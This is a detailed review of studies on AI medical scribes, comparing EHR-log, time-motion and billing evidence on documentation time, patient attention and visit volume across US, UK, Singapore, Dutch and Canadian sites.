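### Chicago: volunteers matched with similar colleagues

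The University of Chicago offered Abridge to all its outpatient physicians and advanced practice clinicians for three months from July 2024. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, by Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, compared 125 volunteers with 478 clinicians who did not take part.

The volunteers were more often women and physicians than the other clinicians, and they already used the EHR more skilfully. The researchers therefore estimated each clinician's chance of volunteering from characteristics such as specialty, experience and earlier note-writing time. They weighted volunteers by their chance of not volunteering and non-volunteers by their chance of volunteering. A volunteer with a 90% chance of signing up counts for 0.1, and one with a 50% chance counts for 0.5. The comparison therefore relies most on clinicians whose chance of volunteering was near 50%. After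 weighting, the two groups matched on every listed characteristic, but the researchers could not match them on enthusiasm for new technology, which nobody had measured.

Scribe users spent 1.8 minutes (15.9%) less on notes per appointment and 2.4 minutes (8.5%) less in the EHR than the weighted controls. After-hours work, appointment length and the number of appointments did not differ significantly.

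Pearlman and colleagues multiply the 2.4 minutes by 20 patients to get 48 minutes a day, which they say clinicians could redirect to patient care, among other things. The logs do not show that anyone did. Appointment length doesn't settle the question either. The median was 1.3 hours, and the measurement appears to start at check-in, so it probably includes time in the waiting room. A doctor could therefore spend several more minutes with each patient without changing it noticeably.

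The volunteers used the scribe in 48% of their appointments. Among the quarter who used it in more than 80% of appointments, median note time fell from 10.5 to 6.8 minutes. In the next quarter it fell by about half a minute, and in the lowest quarter it did not change. These before-and-after comparisons are unweighted, and the heaviest users also started with the longest notes.

### An emergency department, encounter by encounter

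Emergency physicians at Stanford decide patient by patient whether to use DAX Copilot. An earlier study of the department, described above, could not tell whether differences came from the software or from physicians using it for easier cases. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using 13 months of logs covering 10,344 encounters and 100 attending physicians. They included only encounters that a single physician handled from start to finish without a human scribe.

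The physicians used the AI scribe in 18.2% of these encounters, and again favoured simpler ones. Scribed patients were younger and had less urgent conditions, and 30% were seen by telemedicine, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for age, urgency, number of diagnoses, area of the department, and each physician's usual pace. Usual pace alone explained 39% of the variation in documentation time.

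After adjustment, physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds (28%) per scribed encounter on documentation during the shift. Total EHR time fell by only 56.6 seconds, and documentation after the shift rose by 9.1 seconds. Other EHR work or editing at the end of the day may therefore have offset some of the saving. The amounts are small, and the interval for the reduction in total EHR time, 40 to 73 seconds, is wide enough that the shift to other tasks could be close to zero.

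Preiksaitis and colleagues tested whether easy cases still explained the result by examining EHR work that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders. If physicians had picked simpler patients, time spent on this work should have fallen too, but it largely did not. This is fairly good evidence that case selection does not fully explain the time saved.

They also shuffled the scribe label at random among each physician's own encounters 200 times, and the difference disappeared. This rules out chance, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the original difference arose because physicians used the scribe more often with easy patients, since shuffling would remove that link too.

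Stanford's physicians would save 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift if they used the scribe for all 20 patients, but only about four and a half minutes at the rate they actually used it.

### Permanente: large totals and small savings

The biggest total comes from The Permanente Medical Group, the physicians' organisation for Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. In *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*, Feldheim (2025) reports that 7,260 of its physicians used AI scribes in 2,576,627 encounters between October 2023 and December 2024, saving an estimated 15,791 hours of documentation. Feldheim equates this with 1,794 eight-hour workdays, but it is about 1,974.

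The 15,791 hours saved average 22 seconds per encounter and a little more than two hours per physician over 63 weeks. The top third of users accounted for 89% of activations. Even if they also got nine-tenths of the saved time, they would have saved about six hours each over that period.

The saving per encounter is small partly because the estimate compares users with non-users, who were also getting faster. Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* that, in Permanente's earlier pilot, time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter among users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. Users' time fell by 30 seconds, only 12 seconds more than non-users' time.

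Permanente's logs also showed that inbox time rose while time on notes and orders fell. Clinicians may have moved some of the saved time to patient messages, but the increase was small, and inbox volume can rise for reasons unrelated to scribes.

### Evenings and chart closure

After-hours work fell significantly at Permanente but not in the five-site study or in Chicago, and it rose slightly in Stanford's emergency department. A systematic review, *Predictive Analytics and Workflow Automation to Reduce Administrative Burden and Clinician Burnout*, also found mixed results across a wider set of studies, including some in which after-hours EHR work increased.

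In October 2026, Jefferson Health reported that scribe users cut evening and weekend EHR work by up to 16.6%, and that advanced practice clinicians got back 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*). The difference between clinician groups is consistent with the five-site study, in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about twice as much documentation time as attending physicians. The 16.6% figure is harder to interpret because "up to" gives the best result, not the average.

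Jefferson's headline figure, charts closed up to 39% faster, measures the time from the visit until the clinician signs the note, which includes lunch, sleep and other patients. In Chicago, median closure time among scribe users fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours, but their time in notes fell by only half a minute per appointment. After weighting, the improvement in closure time was no longer statistically significant. A note that is finished sooner is useful to the next clinician who opens the record, but closure time is a poor measure of how long anyone worked.

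### Why the percentages differ

Savings in note-writing time range from almost nothing to a third or more, depending on whom the researchers counted as a user and which denominator they used.

| Site | Who or what counts | Saving in note-writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Five academic systems | Everyone given access | 16.0 minutes (10%) per eight scheduled hours |
| Chicago, all users | Volunteers who used the scribe at least once | 1.8 minutes (15.9%) per appointment |
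| Chicago, heaviest users | Volunteers who used it in over 80% of appointments | 3.7 minutes (35%) per appointment, without a control group |
| Stanford emergency department | Only encounters with the scribe | 73 seconds (28%) per encounter, during the shift |
| Permanente | Encounters with the scribe | 22 seconds per encounter |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in how often clinicians used the scribe. Stanford's 28% saving applies only to encounters in which physicians turned the scribe on. Averaged over all encounters in the study, the saving would be about 5%. The five-site estimate is an intention-to-treat result, so it already includes clinicians who rarely or never used the tool.

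Researchers who exclude light users find larger time savings. In Chicago, the comparison left out clinicians who enrolled but never used the software. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports log data from only the 45 high users among the 79 participants in one medical group's pilot. Even they saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, far less than the hours a week most participants reported saving.

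It is less clear whether heavy users also save more on each note. At Stanford, physicians with above-average use saved 72 seconds per scribed encounter and the rest saved 64, a difference that could easily be chance. At Permanente, the top third of users saved more than twice as much time per note as less frequent users. Practice may make clinicians faster at editing drafts, or clinicians with long notes may both save more and use the tool more. The second explanation fits Permanente's heaviest users, who had spent more time on notes before they got the scribe.

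The estimated time saving also depends on the choice of average. In Chicago, the median time in notes among users fell by 0.5 minutes per appointment (7%), while the weighted comparison of means gave a reduction of 1.8 minutes (15.9%). Both figures come from the same clinicians and logs. The mean gives more weight to the few clinicians who write very long notes, and they have the most time to save.

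Some of the largest reported time savings come from small studies without a comparison group. Kanaparthy and colleagues list a pilot in which 12 dermatologists cut their daily documentation time by 22%, from 90 to 70 minutes. Some of that drop could have happened anyway, since Permanente's non-users also got faster.

### Work that the log leaves out

The most serious gap in the logs is that they omit the time clinicians spend editing drafts on a vendor's own platform. Olsson, Czajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods*, searched for randomised trials that measured total documentation time up to the final signature. They identified four trials, including the one at UCLA, and concluded that none had counted this editing. Editing that takes a minute per note could cancel the whole saving in some studies.

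Their conclusion applies to some studies more than others. The Wisconsin practitioners, whose trial was not among the four, worked inside Epic, and Stanford's emergency physicians also received the draft there. In Chicago, clinicians recorded visits in Abridge's own app and could review the draft before transferring it to the EHR, so the EHR logs probably missed some review time. The five-site study pooled three products and several kinds of roll-out, and its totals would also miss any editing done outside Epic.

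Even when the log captures review time, it does not measure how well anyone reviewed. A physician who signs a draft without reading it spends almost no time in notes, which looks like a large time saving in the data. *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, a scoping review, describes how work moves from writing notes to correcting drafts and watching for omissions, and adds that EHR metrics may not fully capture this supervision.

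The logs also lack information that would make comparisons fairer. Pearlman and colleagues could not separate clinic work from EHR time spent on inpatients. They also had no data on how sick each clinician's patients were, or on which clinicians used the dictation software that had long been available to them. The five-site study excluded clinicians with fewer than five visits in any month, because Epic does not calculate complete measures for them.

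Olsson and colleagues also point out that the time savings recorded in American logs for physicians who type their own notes may not appear at all in hospitals elsewhere. In Sweden, most physicians dictate their notes and a medical secretary types them. For these physicians, an automated scribe replaces the secretary's typing and may add to their own work, since they now have to edit its draft.

### Pooled estimates

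Reviewers who have combined these results into a single number disagree. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which clinicians reviewed and edited AI-generated drafts. The standardised mean difference was −0.72 (interval −0.99 to −0.45), by convention a moderate to large effect. This measure divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of the measurements, which allows researchers to combine minutes per note with hours per day.

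*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reports an estimate of −0.24 for ambient documentation specifically, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which includes no effect. Because the estimate combines only two studies, the reviewers' statistical method multiplies the standard error by about 12.7, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. The wide interval therefore mostly reflects how few studies qualified. The reviewers required a validated measure of workload or burnout, which excluded studies that reported only time. They also note that research on ambient scribes mostly follows volunteers in American outpatient clinics, and rarely for more than three months.

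Standardised differences are hard to convert into minutes because the standard deviation varies between studies. Among adopters in the five-site study, documentation time had a standard deviation of 1.76 hours, so a saving of 16 minutes is a standardised difference of about −0.15. With the same standard deviation, a difference of −0.72 would be a saving of 76 minutes per eight scheduled hours, whereas clinicians in that study who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes.

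## Direct observation: time and attention given to patients

EHR logs cannot show what clinicians do in the consulting room while they are away from the keyboard, so researchers have sat in on visits or filmed them and timed the clinicians' activities. Groups in Singapore, England, the Netherlands and Canada have done this with AI scribes. In Singapore and England, clinicians gave patients a larger share of their attention when a scribe wrote the note. None of the groups found that visits got longer, so patients gained fewer minutes than the increase in share suggests.

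### How observers time a visit

In a time-motion study, an observer sits in the room and presses a button in a timing program each time the clinician changes activity, for example from typing to examining. The program totals the time spent on each activity. The observer can time draft checking and editing that EHR logs don't capture, and can see whether the clinician is looking at the patient.

In direct observation, one observer can watch only one clinician at a time, so most of these studies are small. Clinicians may also behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Observing visits both with and without the scribe cancels out some of this effect. But everyone in the room knows when the scribe is on, and clinicians who expect it to free them from the screen may make a point of looking at the patient.

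The results also depend on how each study defines what it measures. In the Singapore study, eye contact is the time the clinician spends looking directly at the patient. In the English study, "direct care" is time spent speaking to or examining the patient without doing anything else, so time spent listening while typing does not count. If software takes over the typing, measured direct care rises even if the conversation stays the same.

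Both definitions measure attention, which can rise without the patient getting more time. For example, a doctor might give undivided attention for 70% of a 20-minute visit, or 14 minutes. With a scribe the share rises to 80%, but the clinic shortens the visit to 17.5 minutes, so the patient still gets 14 minutes of undivided attention. The visit may feel better because the doctor is less distracted, but the patient has no more time to raise a second problem.

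### Singapore: more eye contact in visits of similar length

Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, studied outpatient clinics at Singapore General Hospital, which had built its own AI scribe, Note Buddy. From the 27 clinicians who had produced at least 30 notes with it in the previous three months, they picked nine whose schedules suited the observers. Each clinician chose two similar clinic sessions no more than two weeks apart, then used the scribe in one and typed notes in the other. The same observer watched both. The observers timed 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe.

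| | Without scribe | With scribe | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, minutes | 5.3 | 4.5 | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Eye contact, share of consultation | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) |
| Consultation length, minutes | 11.5 | 10.9 | −0.7 (−2.6 to +1.1) |
| Total time per patient, minutes | 13.7 | 13.2 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |

Documentation time here is all the time the clinician spent on the computer before, during and immediately after the visit. With the scribe, it includes waiting for the draft, checking it and copying it into the EHR, since Note Buddy could not copy it automatically. The 0.8 minutes is therefore a net saving, unlike some of the savings in EHR logs.

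Tan and colleagues conclude that scribes shift clinicians' effort towards patients but do not speed up clinics. The stronger evidence for the shift is that eight of the nine clinicians made more eye contact with patients when using the scribe. If the scribe had no effect, at least eight of nine would change in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Documentation time fell for seven of the nine, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

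Whether the scribe caused the increase is less certain. The clinicians decided which session to use it in, and could have chosen the easier one. The proportion of new patients was similar in both (33% with the scribe and 31% without), which makes a large mismatch unlikely. Scribe sessions had slightly fewer patients, 9.0 on average against 9.8, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers thought a second observer would be intrusive, so they could not check whether two observers would have timed eye contact alike. They also acknowledge a possible bias from evaluating their own hospital's software.

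The users studied were practised and had been doctors for almost 21 years on average, so the results do not show what newcomers or occasional users would gain.

The study also cannot establish that patients got more minutes of eye contact. Multiplying the share of the consultation spent in eye contact by the average consultation length gives about 8.0 minutes without the scribe and 8.4 with it, or roughly 24 seconds more. The uncertainty in consultation length alone means the true change could be anything from a minute less to almost two minutes more.

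The claim about clinic speed is also too strong. Total time per patient did not change significantly, but the confidence interval includes a saving of 2.6 minutes. In a clinic of ten patients, that would free 26 minutes, enough to see two more. The hospital did not change its appointment schedule during the study, so a faster clinician would have finished early instead of seeing more patients.

### England: a larger rise in undivided attention

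The largest observational study is *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit of Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in London. It describes a National Health Service (NHS) evaluation of the AI scribe Tortus at nine sites. Observers timed consultations at five of them: a general practice, a community hospital and three acute hospitals, including GOSH. They watched each of 104 clinicians see at least nine patients in their usual way, then at least nine more with the scribe.

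The median share of the visit spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and appointment types, the estimated rise was 14.8 percentage points (interval 13.6 to 15.7). Median visit length fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes.

HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025) reported a 23.5% increase in "direct patient interaction time", but that figure is the relative increase in the share of the visit spent on direct care, from 70.0% to 86.5%. Visits also got shorter, so the time rose by less. Multiplying the median share by the median visit length gives about 12.9 minutes of direct care before and 14.6 after, an increase of 1.7 minutes, or about 13%.

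The same article mentions more than 17,000 patient interactions, but observers timed only about 1,070 of them, along with about 1,120 visits without the scribe. The direct-care figure is based on those timed visits.

Time on everything except direct care fell by about 3.2 minutes per visit. About half of this went to direct care and half to shorter visits. But GOSH DRIVE counted only work that began before the patient left, so it excluded later edits to the draft. Some of the apparent shortening could therefore be work that clinicians postponed. Observers in Singapore avoided this problem by timing each patient through to the finished note, and they found no significant change in total time.

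The study has other weaknesses. The clinicians were volunteers, and all of them worked without the scribe first, so anything else that changed between the two stages, such as clinicians getting used to an observer, would look like an effect of the software. GOSH was also working with Tortus as an innovation partner. Still, a rise of about 15 points is large, and in a smaller earlier pilot, 11 GOSH clinicians also raised their direct-care share, from 71% to 80%, while visits stayed at about 20 minutes.

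GOSH DRIVE found no significant difference in overall patient satisfaction between 251 surveys collected before the scribe was introduced and 186 collected with it. Ratings were already very positive, which left little room for improvement, and different patients answered at each stage. In Singapore, 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more, but the researchers did not survey anyone after a visit without the scribe.

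### Attention converted into minutes

The table below gives rough minutes of attention, calculated by multiplying each study's average or median share by its visit length. The Toronto row comes from a simulation described in the next part and covers only the conversation between doctor and patient, not the paperwork afterwards.

| | What counts as attention | Share of visit | Visit length, minutes | Attention, minutes |
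|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Eye contact | 70% → 77% | 11.5 → 10.9 | 8.0 → 8.4 |
| GOSH pilot | Direct care without multitasking | 71% → 80% | about 20, unchanged | 14.2 → 16.0 |
| Five NHS sites | Direct care without multitasking | 70% → 87% | 18.4 → 16.9 | 12.9 → 14.6 |
| Toronto simulation | Conversation without typing or writing | 75% → almost 100% | 12.8 → 10.9 | 9.6 → 10.8 |

In each case the patient gains between half a minute and two minutes of attention. The doctor had previously spent that time in the same room doing something else. None of these studies shows longer visits.

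### Why a simulation found a 69% saving

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians in a mock clinic in Toronto for *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. Each physician saw four patients, played by members of the research team, and typed the notes for two visits and used one of several commercial AI scribes for the other two. The team coded the video second by second. Documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a fall of 69%, compared with a fall of 10% in the five-site log study.

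Much of the gap comes from what counted as documentation. Murray and colleagues included typing, handwriting and pasting the draft into the record, but not reading the draft or waiting for it to appear. The average time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds with the scribe, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

A fairer comparison counts all the time after the conversation, plus any typing or writing during it. By this measure, physicians spent about 349 seconds per visit without the scribe and 211 seconds with it, or 40% less. This is close to the 35% fall in note time among Chicago's heaviest users.

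Differences in how often clinicians used the scribe may account for much of the rest. The scribe group used it in every visit, but a clinician who saves 40% on each scribed visit and uses the scribe in only a third of visits saves about 13% overall.

The mock clinic also suited the software in ways a real one would not. The patients were all new, with almost nothing in their records, so nearly all the information needed for the note came up in the conversation. A real follow-up note may also draw on old letters and test results. An error in an actor's record would not harm a patient, so the physicians may have checked drafts less carefully than usual. For both simple and complex cases, they always typed a note for one patient before using the scribe for another, so they had more practice with the room and the test record system by the time they used the scribe.

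GOSH's own evaluations show that time savings can shrink outside a simulation. In the simulation, with eight clinicians and professional actors, the scribe shortened consultations by 26%, or 3 minutes 13 seconds. Visit length did not change in the pilot with real families. At the five NHS sites, the average clinician's visits became about 6% shorter.

Even in Toronto, the whole encounter, including the paperwork, did not get significantly shorter. It took 923 seconds without the scribe and 861 with it (p = 0.44). Physicians had spent 194 seconds typing during the conversation. With the scribe, they stopped doing so but typed more afterwards. Patients would probably notice the change during the conversation but not the extra typing later.

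### Doctors who barely typed

A scribe can only return attention that typing had taken away. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study of 12 general practitioners (GPs) who had never used an AI scribe. The researchers observed each GP for two days without the software and two days with it, for a total of 535 consultations.

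Documentation time fell by 43 seconds per consultation (interval 31 to 56). Consultations were 61 seconds shorter on average, but this change was not quite statistically significant (interval 132 seconds shorter to 1 second longer). Patients' ratings of communication and of the consultation's outcome did not change.

In interviews, almost all the GPs said they had hardly typed during consultations even before using the scribe, so it did not change how they dealt with patients. Most patients said they noticed no difference, although some felt that their GP paid them more attention. The scribe mostly saved time that doctors had spent writing notes outside the conversation, which may be why the Dutch patients' experience did not improve.

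Some GPs used to type while patients undressed for an examination, but with the scribe they waited. One GP used the time saved for extra care, dealing with more complaints in the same consultation. Others spent it on running the practice.

Unlike the Singapore clinicians, the GPs were new to the tool, and they had it for only two days. Their documentation time fell by an estimated one second or so with each additional consultation, but the interval for that trend includes zero, so they may not have become faster with practice. A direct link between the scribe and the EHR saved no further time, though only two of the 12 GPs had one.

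Researchers have observed far fewer visits on hospital wards than in clinics. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (16 September 2026) followed clinicians from several professions and hospitals before and after they received a scribe. It measured documentation time, note quality and the experience of patients and clinicians, and concluded that the scribe reduced the documentation burden. Like the English evaluation, it compared two periods, so changes in staffing or patients between them could account for part of the result.

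### More patients per shift in the NHS

At four sites, the NHS evaluation relied on routine records, mostly because an observer could not be present at every encounter. One was the emergency department at St George's Hospital in London, where 24 clinicians used the scribe. The average number of patients each clinician saw per shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36. The first clinical note was completed seven minutes faster on average, and the time from a clinician taking on a patient to that patient being ready to leave or be admitted fell by about 7%.

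This is evidence of higher throughput. But the comparison has no group of colleagues without the scribe, and the number of patients an emergency doctor sees depends heavily on arrivals and staffing. Without an observer, it is also impossible to tell whether each patient got more, less or the same amount of the doctor's time.

York Health Economics Consortium, which GOSH commissioned to value the saving, extrapolated the result to all of England. It estimated 9,259 extra emergency attendances a day, worth £658 million a year. The daily figure assumes all 11,055 emergency doctors in England work on the same day. The consortium's model has each of them working 220 days a year, which lowers the average to about 5,600 a day. The projection also assumes doctors spend 80% of the time they save seeing more patients. The consortium says this share may vary with staffing and shift patterns, and that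 data from one hospital may not apply elsewhere.

London's ambulance service got mixed results. In its telephone hub, 11 clinicians using the scribe assessed 2.3 patients an hour, compared with 2.0 for colleagues without it. GOSH DRIVE did not compare the 11 clinicians' speed with their own speed before the pilot, so they may already have been faster than their colleagues.

Seven ambulance clinicians spent 41 minutes at the scene with patients they took to hospital, down from 44 before the scribe. After handing the patient over, they took 15 minutes to get back on call, up from 14. Despite the shorter time at the scene, they saw 0.7% fewer patients per shift. The figures don't show whether the three minutes saved at the scene had been spent on the patient or on paperwork.

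## Visit and billing data: whether freed time becomes more appointments

Clinics record every appointment and bill for nearly all of them, so researchers can check whether clinicians see more patients once they have an AI scribe. Three American studies, each in a single health system, found that clinicians billed for more work after getting a scribe, with increases ranging from 6% to about 20%. In the one study that gives both figures as percentages, visits rose half as much as billed work. Extra appointments therefore explain part of the extra billing, and hospitals and insurers disagree about the rest.

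### San Francisco: less than one extra visit a week

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 attending physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) through 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The health system began offering its physicians one of two scribes in August 2023 and widened the offer in March 2024. It did not ask anyone to see more patients in return. The researchers compared the change among the 698 physicians who got a scribe with the change among the 867 who did not.

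Physicians with a scribe saw 0.80 more patients a week than predicted from the comparison (interval 0.05 to 1.56). They also billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) (interval 0.86 to 2.75). UCSF gives these increases as 2.8% and 5.8% in its own summary of the study.

The percentages imply that a physician had been seeing about 29 patients a week and billing about 31 RVUs, or 1.1 per visit. At that rate, the extra 0.80 visits brought in about 0.9 RVUs, half of the 1.81 increase. The other half must have come from billing more for each visit. RVUs per visit did rise by 0.04 (interval 0.02 to 0.07), or about 1.2 RVUs over 29 visits. The two parts add up to slightly more than 1.81, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

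The increase per visit is harder to interpret than the extra visits. The researchers adjusted for visit length, whether the patient was new, and a score of the patient's chronic illnesses over the previous year, so longer visits don't explain the increase, and neither do sicker patients, as far as the score captures illness. Physicians may have dealt with harder problems in the same time, or billed more for the same work. Holmgren says the study doesn't show which.

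Insurers did not deny a larger share of claims from physicians with a scribe. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. But the data stop in April 2025, before some large insurers began automatically paying for high-level visits at a lower level, and these reduced payments do not necessarily count as denials.

UCSF also supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters in the five-site log study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which found a smaller increase of 0.49 visits a week. Many of the same physicians are in both studies, so the two results are not independent.

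### A 35-wRVU increase that the visits don't explain

Aslim and colleagues report much larger effects at the academic network that uses Abridge. The network gave physicians access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With access, physicians held five to six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their total billed work rose by about 35 wRVUs a month.

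The reported increase of 35 wRVUs is 15% of the earlier monthly average of 226.8, not the stated 21%. A 21% increase would be about 48 wRVUs. One of the three numbers must be wrong, or the percentage refers to a different average.

The reported visits also account for only part of the 35 wRVUs, as the table shows. Billing a visit at level 5 (2.80 wRVUs) instead of level 3 (1.30) adds 1.50 wRVUs.

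| Assumption | Calculation | wRVUs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Six extra visits, all at level 5, and three existing visits raised from level 3 to 5 | 6 × 2.80 + 3 × 1.50 | 21.3 |
| Six extra visits, all at level 3, and three existing visits raised from level 3 to 5 | 6 × 1.30 + 3 × 1.50 | 12.3 |
| Increase that Aslim and colleagues report | | about 35 |

The first row would add nine visits at level 4 or 5, but the researchers found only three. The second row fits their counts and explains about a third of the increase.

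The gap could come from physicians billing some visits at level 5 instead of level 4, which would leave the combined count of high-level visits unchanged. Each such change adds less than 1.50 wRVUs, so it would take more than 15 a month to explain the whole gap. Physicians also earn wRVUs for operations, procedures and hospital care, which may have increased too. Some of the gap could also be statistical error, because the researchers estimated each outcome separately. A breakdown of wRVUs by type of service would settle the question, but they do not provide one.

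Physicians' low use of the software is another reason for doubt. They produced an average of 29 AI-drafted notes a month. If the scribe caused the whole increase, each of those notes added 1.2 wRVUs, nearly the value of another level 3 visit. Use climbed to almost 80 notes a month after a year, but wRVUs rose within the first few months, when physicians were producing far fewer notes. Something else probably changed at about the same time, or the estimate is too high.

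The five or six extra appointments are more plausible. Recordings lasted roughly 20 minutes per note, so six more visits would take about two hours a month. A physician would free two hours in seven or eight full clinic days at the five-site study's rate of 16 minutes saved per eight scheduled hours.

### Primary care in Massachusetts: a gain that took weeks to appear

I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) summarises a study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* of 14 primary care practices in one Massachusetts health system. Of 181 eligible clinicians, 66 volunteered for a programme in which AI software drafted each note and a remote human scribe reviewed it, finished it and entered it in the EHR.

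Ten days after a clinician started, wRVUs were 1.5% above baseline, which could be chance (interval −0.2% to 3.2%). By day 50 they were 12.1% above it (interval 5.7% to 18.9%). After-hours work was 32% above baseline on day 10 but 42% below it on day 50, so someone evaluating the programme after only two weeks would have concluded that it increased after-hours work.

The researchers measured financial productivity only in wRVUs, so the 12.1% increase could come from more visits, higher billing levels or both. The volunteers had larger patient panels than their colleagues, an average of 691 patients compared with 544, and may have had more unmet demand. Because a person finished every note, the result does not show what clinicians would gain from software whose drafts they have to check themselves.

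| Study | Extra visits | Extra billed work |
|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues, UCSF | 0.80 a week (2.8%) | 1.81 RVUs a week (5.8%) |
| Aslim and colleagues, Abridge network | 5 to 6 a month | about 35 wRVUs a month (15% or 21%) |
| Massachusetts primary care, AI with a human scribe | no separate figure | 12.1% by day 50 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, five sites | 0.49 a week (1.7%) | $167 a month |

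The UCSF increase is about 3.5 visits and 8 RVUs a month. Aslim and colleagues' estimate is about one and a half times as large for visits, but more than four times as large for billed work. The visit estimates are fairly close, at about one more patient a week, or slightly fewer, for a physician with a scribe.

### How many appointments the saved minutes can hold

The five-site study gives enough detail to compare the time saved with the extra visits. Adopters saw 28.2 patients a week before they got a scribe. The scribe then saved them 16 minutes of documentation for every 480 scheduled minutes, or one-thirtieth of their scheduled time. If all appointments are equally long and every scheduled hour is booked, the scribe frees time for 0.94 of an appointment a week, whatever the appointment length. With half-hour appointments, that is about 28 minutes.

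Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week than expected, which would fill 52% of the freed slot. But visits also create EHR work outside clinic hours, and adopters averaged about 3.5 hours of it per eight scheduled hours, or 0.44 of a slot for each slot booked. Including that work, the extra visits use about 0.70 of a slot, or three-quarters of the time saved. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the work outside clinic hours, such as answering messages, does not depend on the number of visits.

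Whether saved time can become more appointments depends on when clinicians save it and whether their schedules were already full. Clinicians save a minute or so after each patient, and sixteen separate minutes can't be booked as one appointment. Some of the saving also comes in the evening, when the clinic is closed. If some slots were already empty, clinicians could have filled them without saving any time.

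The next table repeats the calculation for different groups of clinicians. An asterisk marks an increase in visits whose confidence interval includes zero.

| Group | Visits a week before | Slots freed a week | Extra visits a week | Share of freed slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 28.2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 52% |
| Primary care | 36.3 | 2.03 | 0.18* | 9% |
| Medical specialties | 24.8 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 104% |
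| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 30.7 | 1.77 | 1.94 | 110% |
| Attending physicians | 27.9 | 0.77 | 0.24* | 31% |
| Scribe used in at least half of visits | 30.2 | 1.72 | 1.02 | 59% |

Primary care clinicians saved enough time for two more visits a week but added almost none. Even the upper limit of the confidence interval, 0.83 extra visits a week, would use only about 40% of the saved time. Medical specialists saved a third as much time and added as many visits as would fit in it. When paperwork is included, medical specialists, nurse practitioners, and physician assistants all added more work than their saved time could cover, so some of the extra visits probably filled slots that had been empty.

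Primary care clinicians were already seeing the most patients, and their schedules may have had no room for more. They may also have wanted the time for something else. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

A few hospitals report larger increases. In *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, the chief medical information officer of Memorial Healthcare System in Florida said that appointments per day rose 6% and documentation time per visit fell 17.5%, or about five minutes. If five minutes is 17.5%, physicians had been spending nearly 29 minutes documenting each visit, far longer than in any of the log studies. The figures also have no comparison group.

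*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed clinicians' comments and found several who doubted that scribes let them see more patients. One wrote that the software "didn't make it any easier to see more patients". Many saw its value in complete notes and support for billing codes.

### Whether an extra appointment is time returned to patients

Aslim and colleagues describe the extra appointments and more complex visits as a shift toward "patient-centered care". The extra appointments help the people who get them, but the researchers did not measure how long physicians spent with each patient, so the study can't show whether the visits themselves became more patient-centred.

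The best argument for extra visits is that they improve access to care. The 1,809 adopters in the five-site study added an average of 0.49 visits a week each, or nearly 900 a week in total. Patients often wait a long time to see medical specialists, the group that added visits most reliably.

This argument depends on who gets the appointments. A clinic could give them to new patients from a waiting list or use them to bring existing patients back sooner, but only seeing new patients directly shortens the list. The studies by Holmgren, Aslim, Rotenstein and their colleagues did not measure waiting times. Since visits fell overall during the five-site study, most of the 900 appointments would otherwise have been lost.

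Researchers at Kaiser Permanente make the opposing case in an editorial published with the five-site study. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes their warning that health systems which rely on visit volume to justify the cost of AI scribes "risk squandering the benefits of time savings". They would rather see the time go into better care, and they want researchers to measure patients' experience, health outcomes and equity. They add that a scribe can pay for itself in other ways, such as by keeping clinicians from leaving.

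The Medical Republic's article also makes the risk look more immediate than it is, because in one place it reports the gain as half a visit per eight-hour day. Rotenstein and colleagues measured half a visit per week, and at that rate few patients would notice a more crowded clinic.

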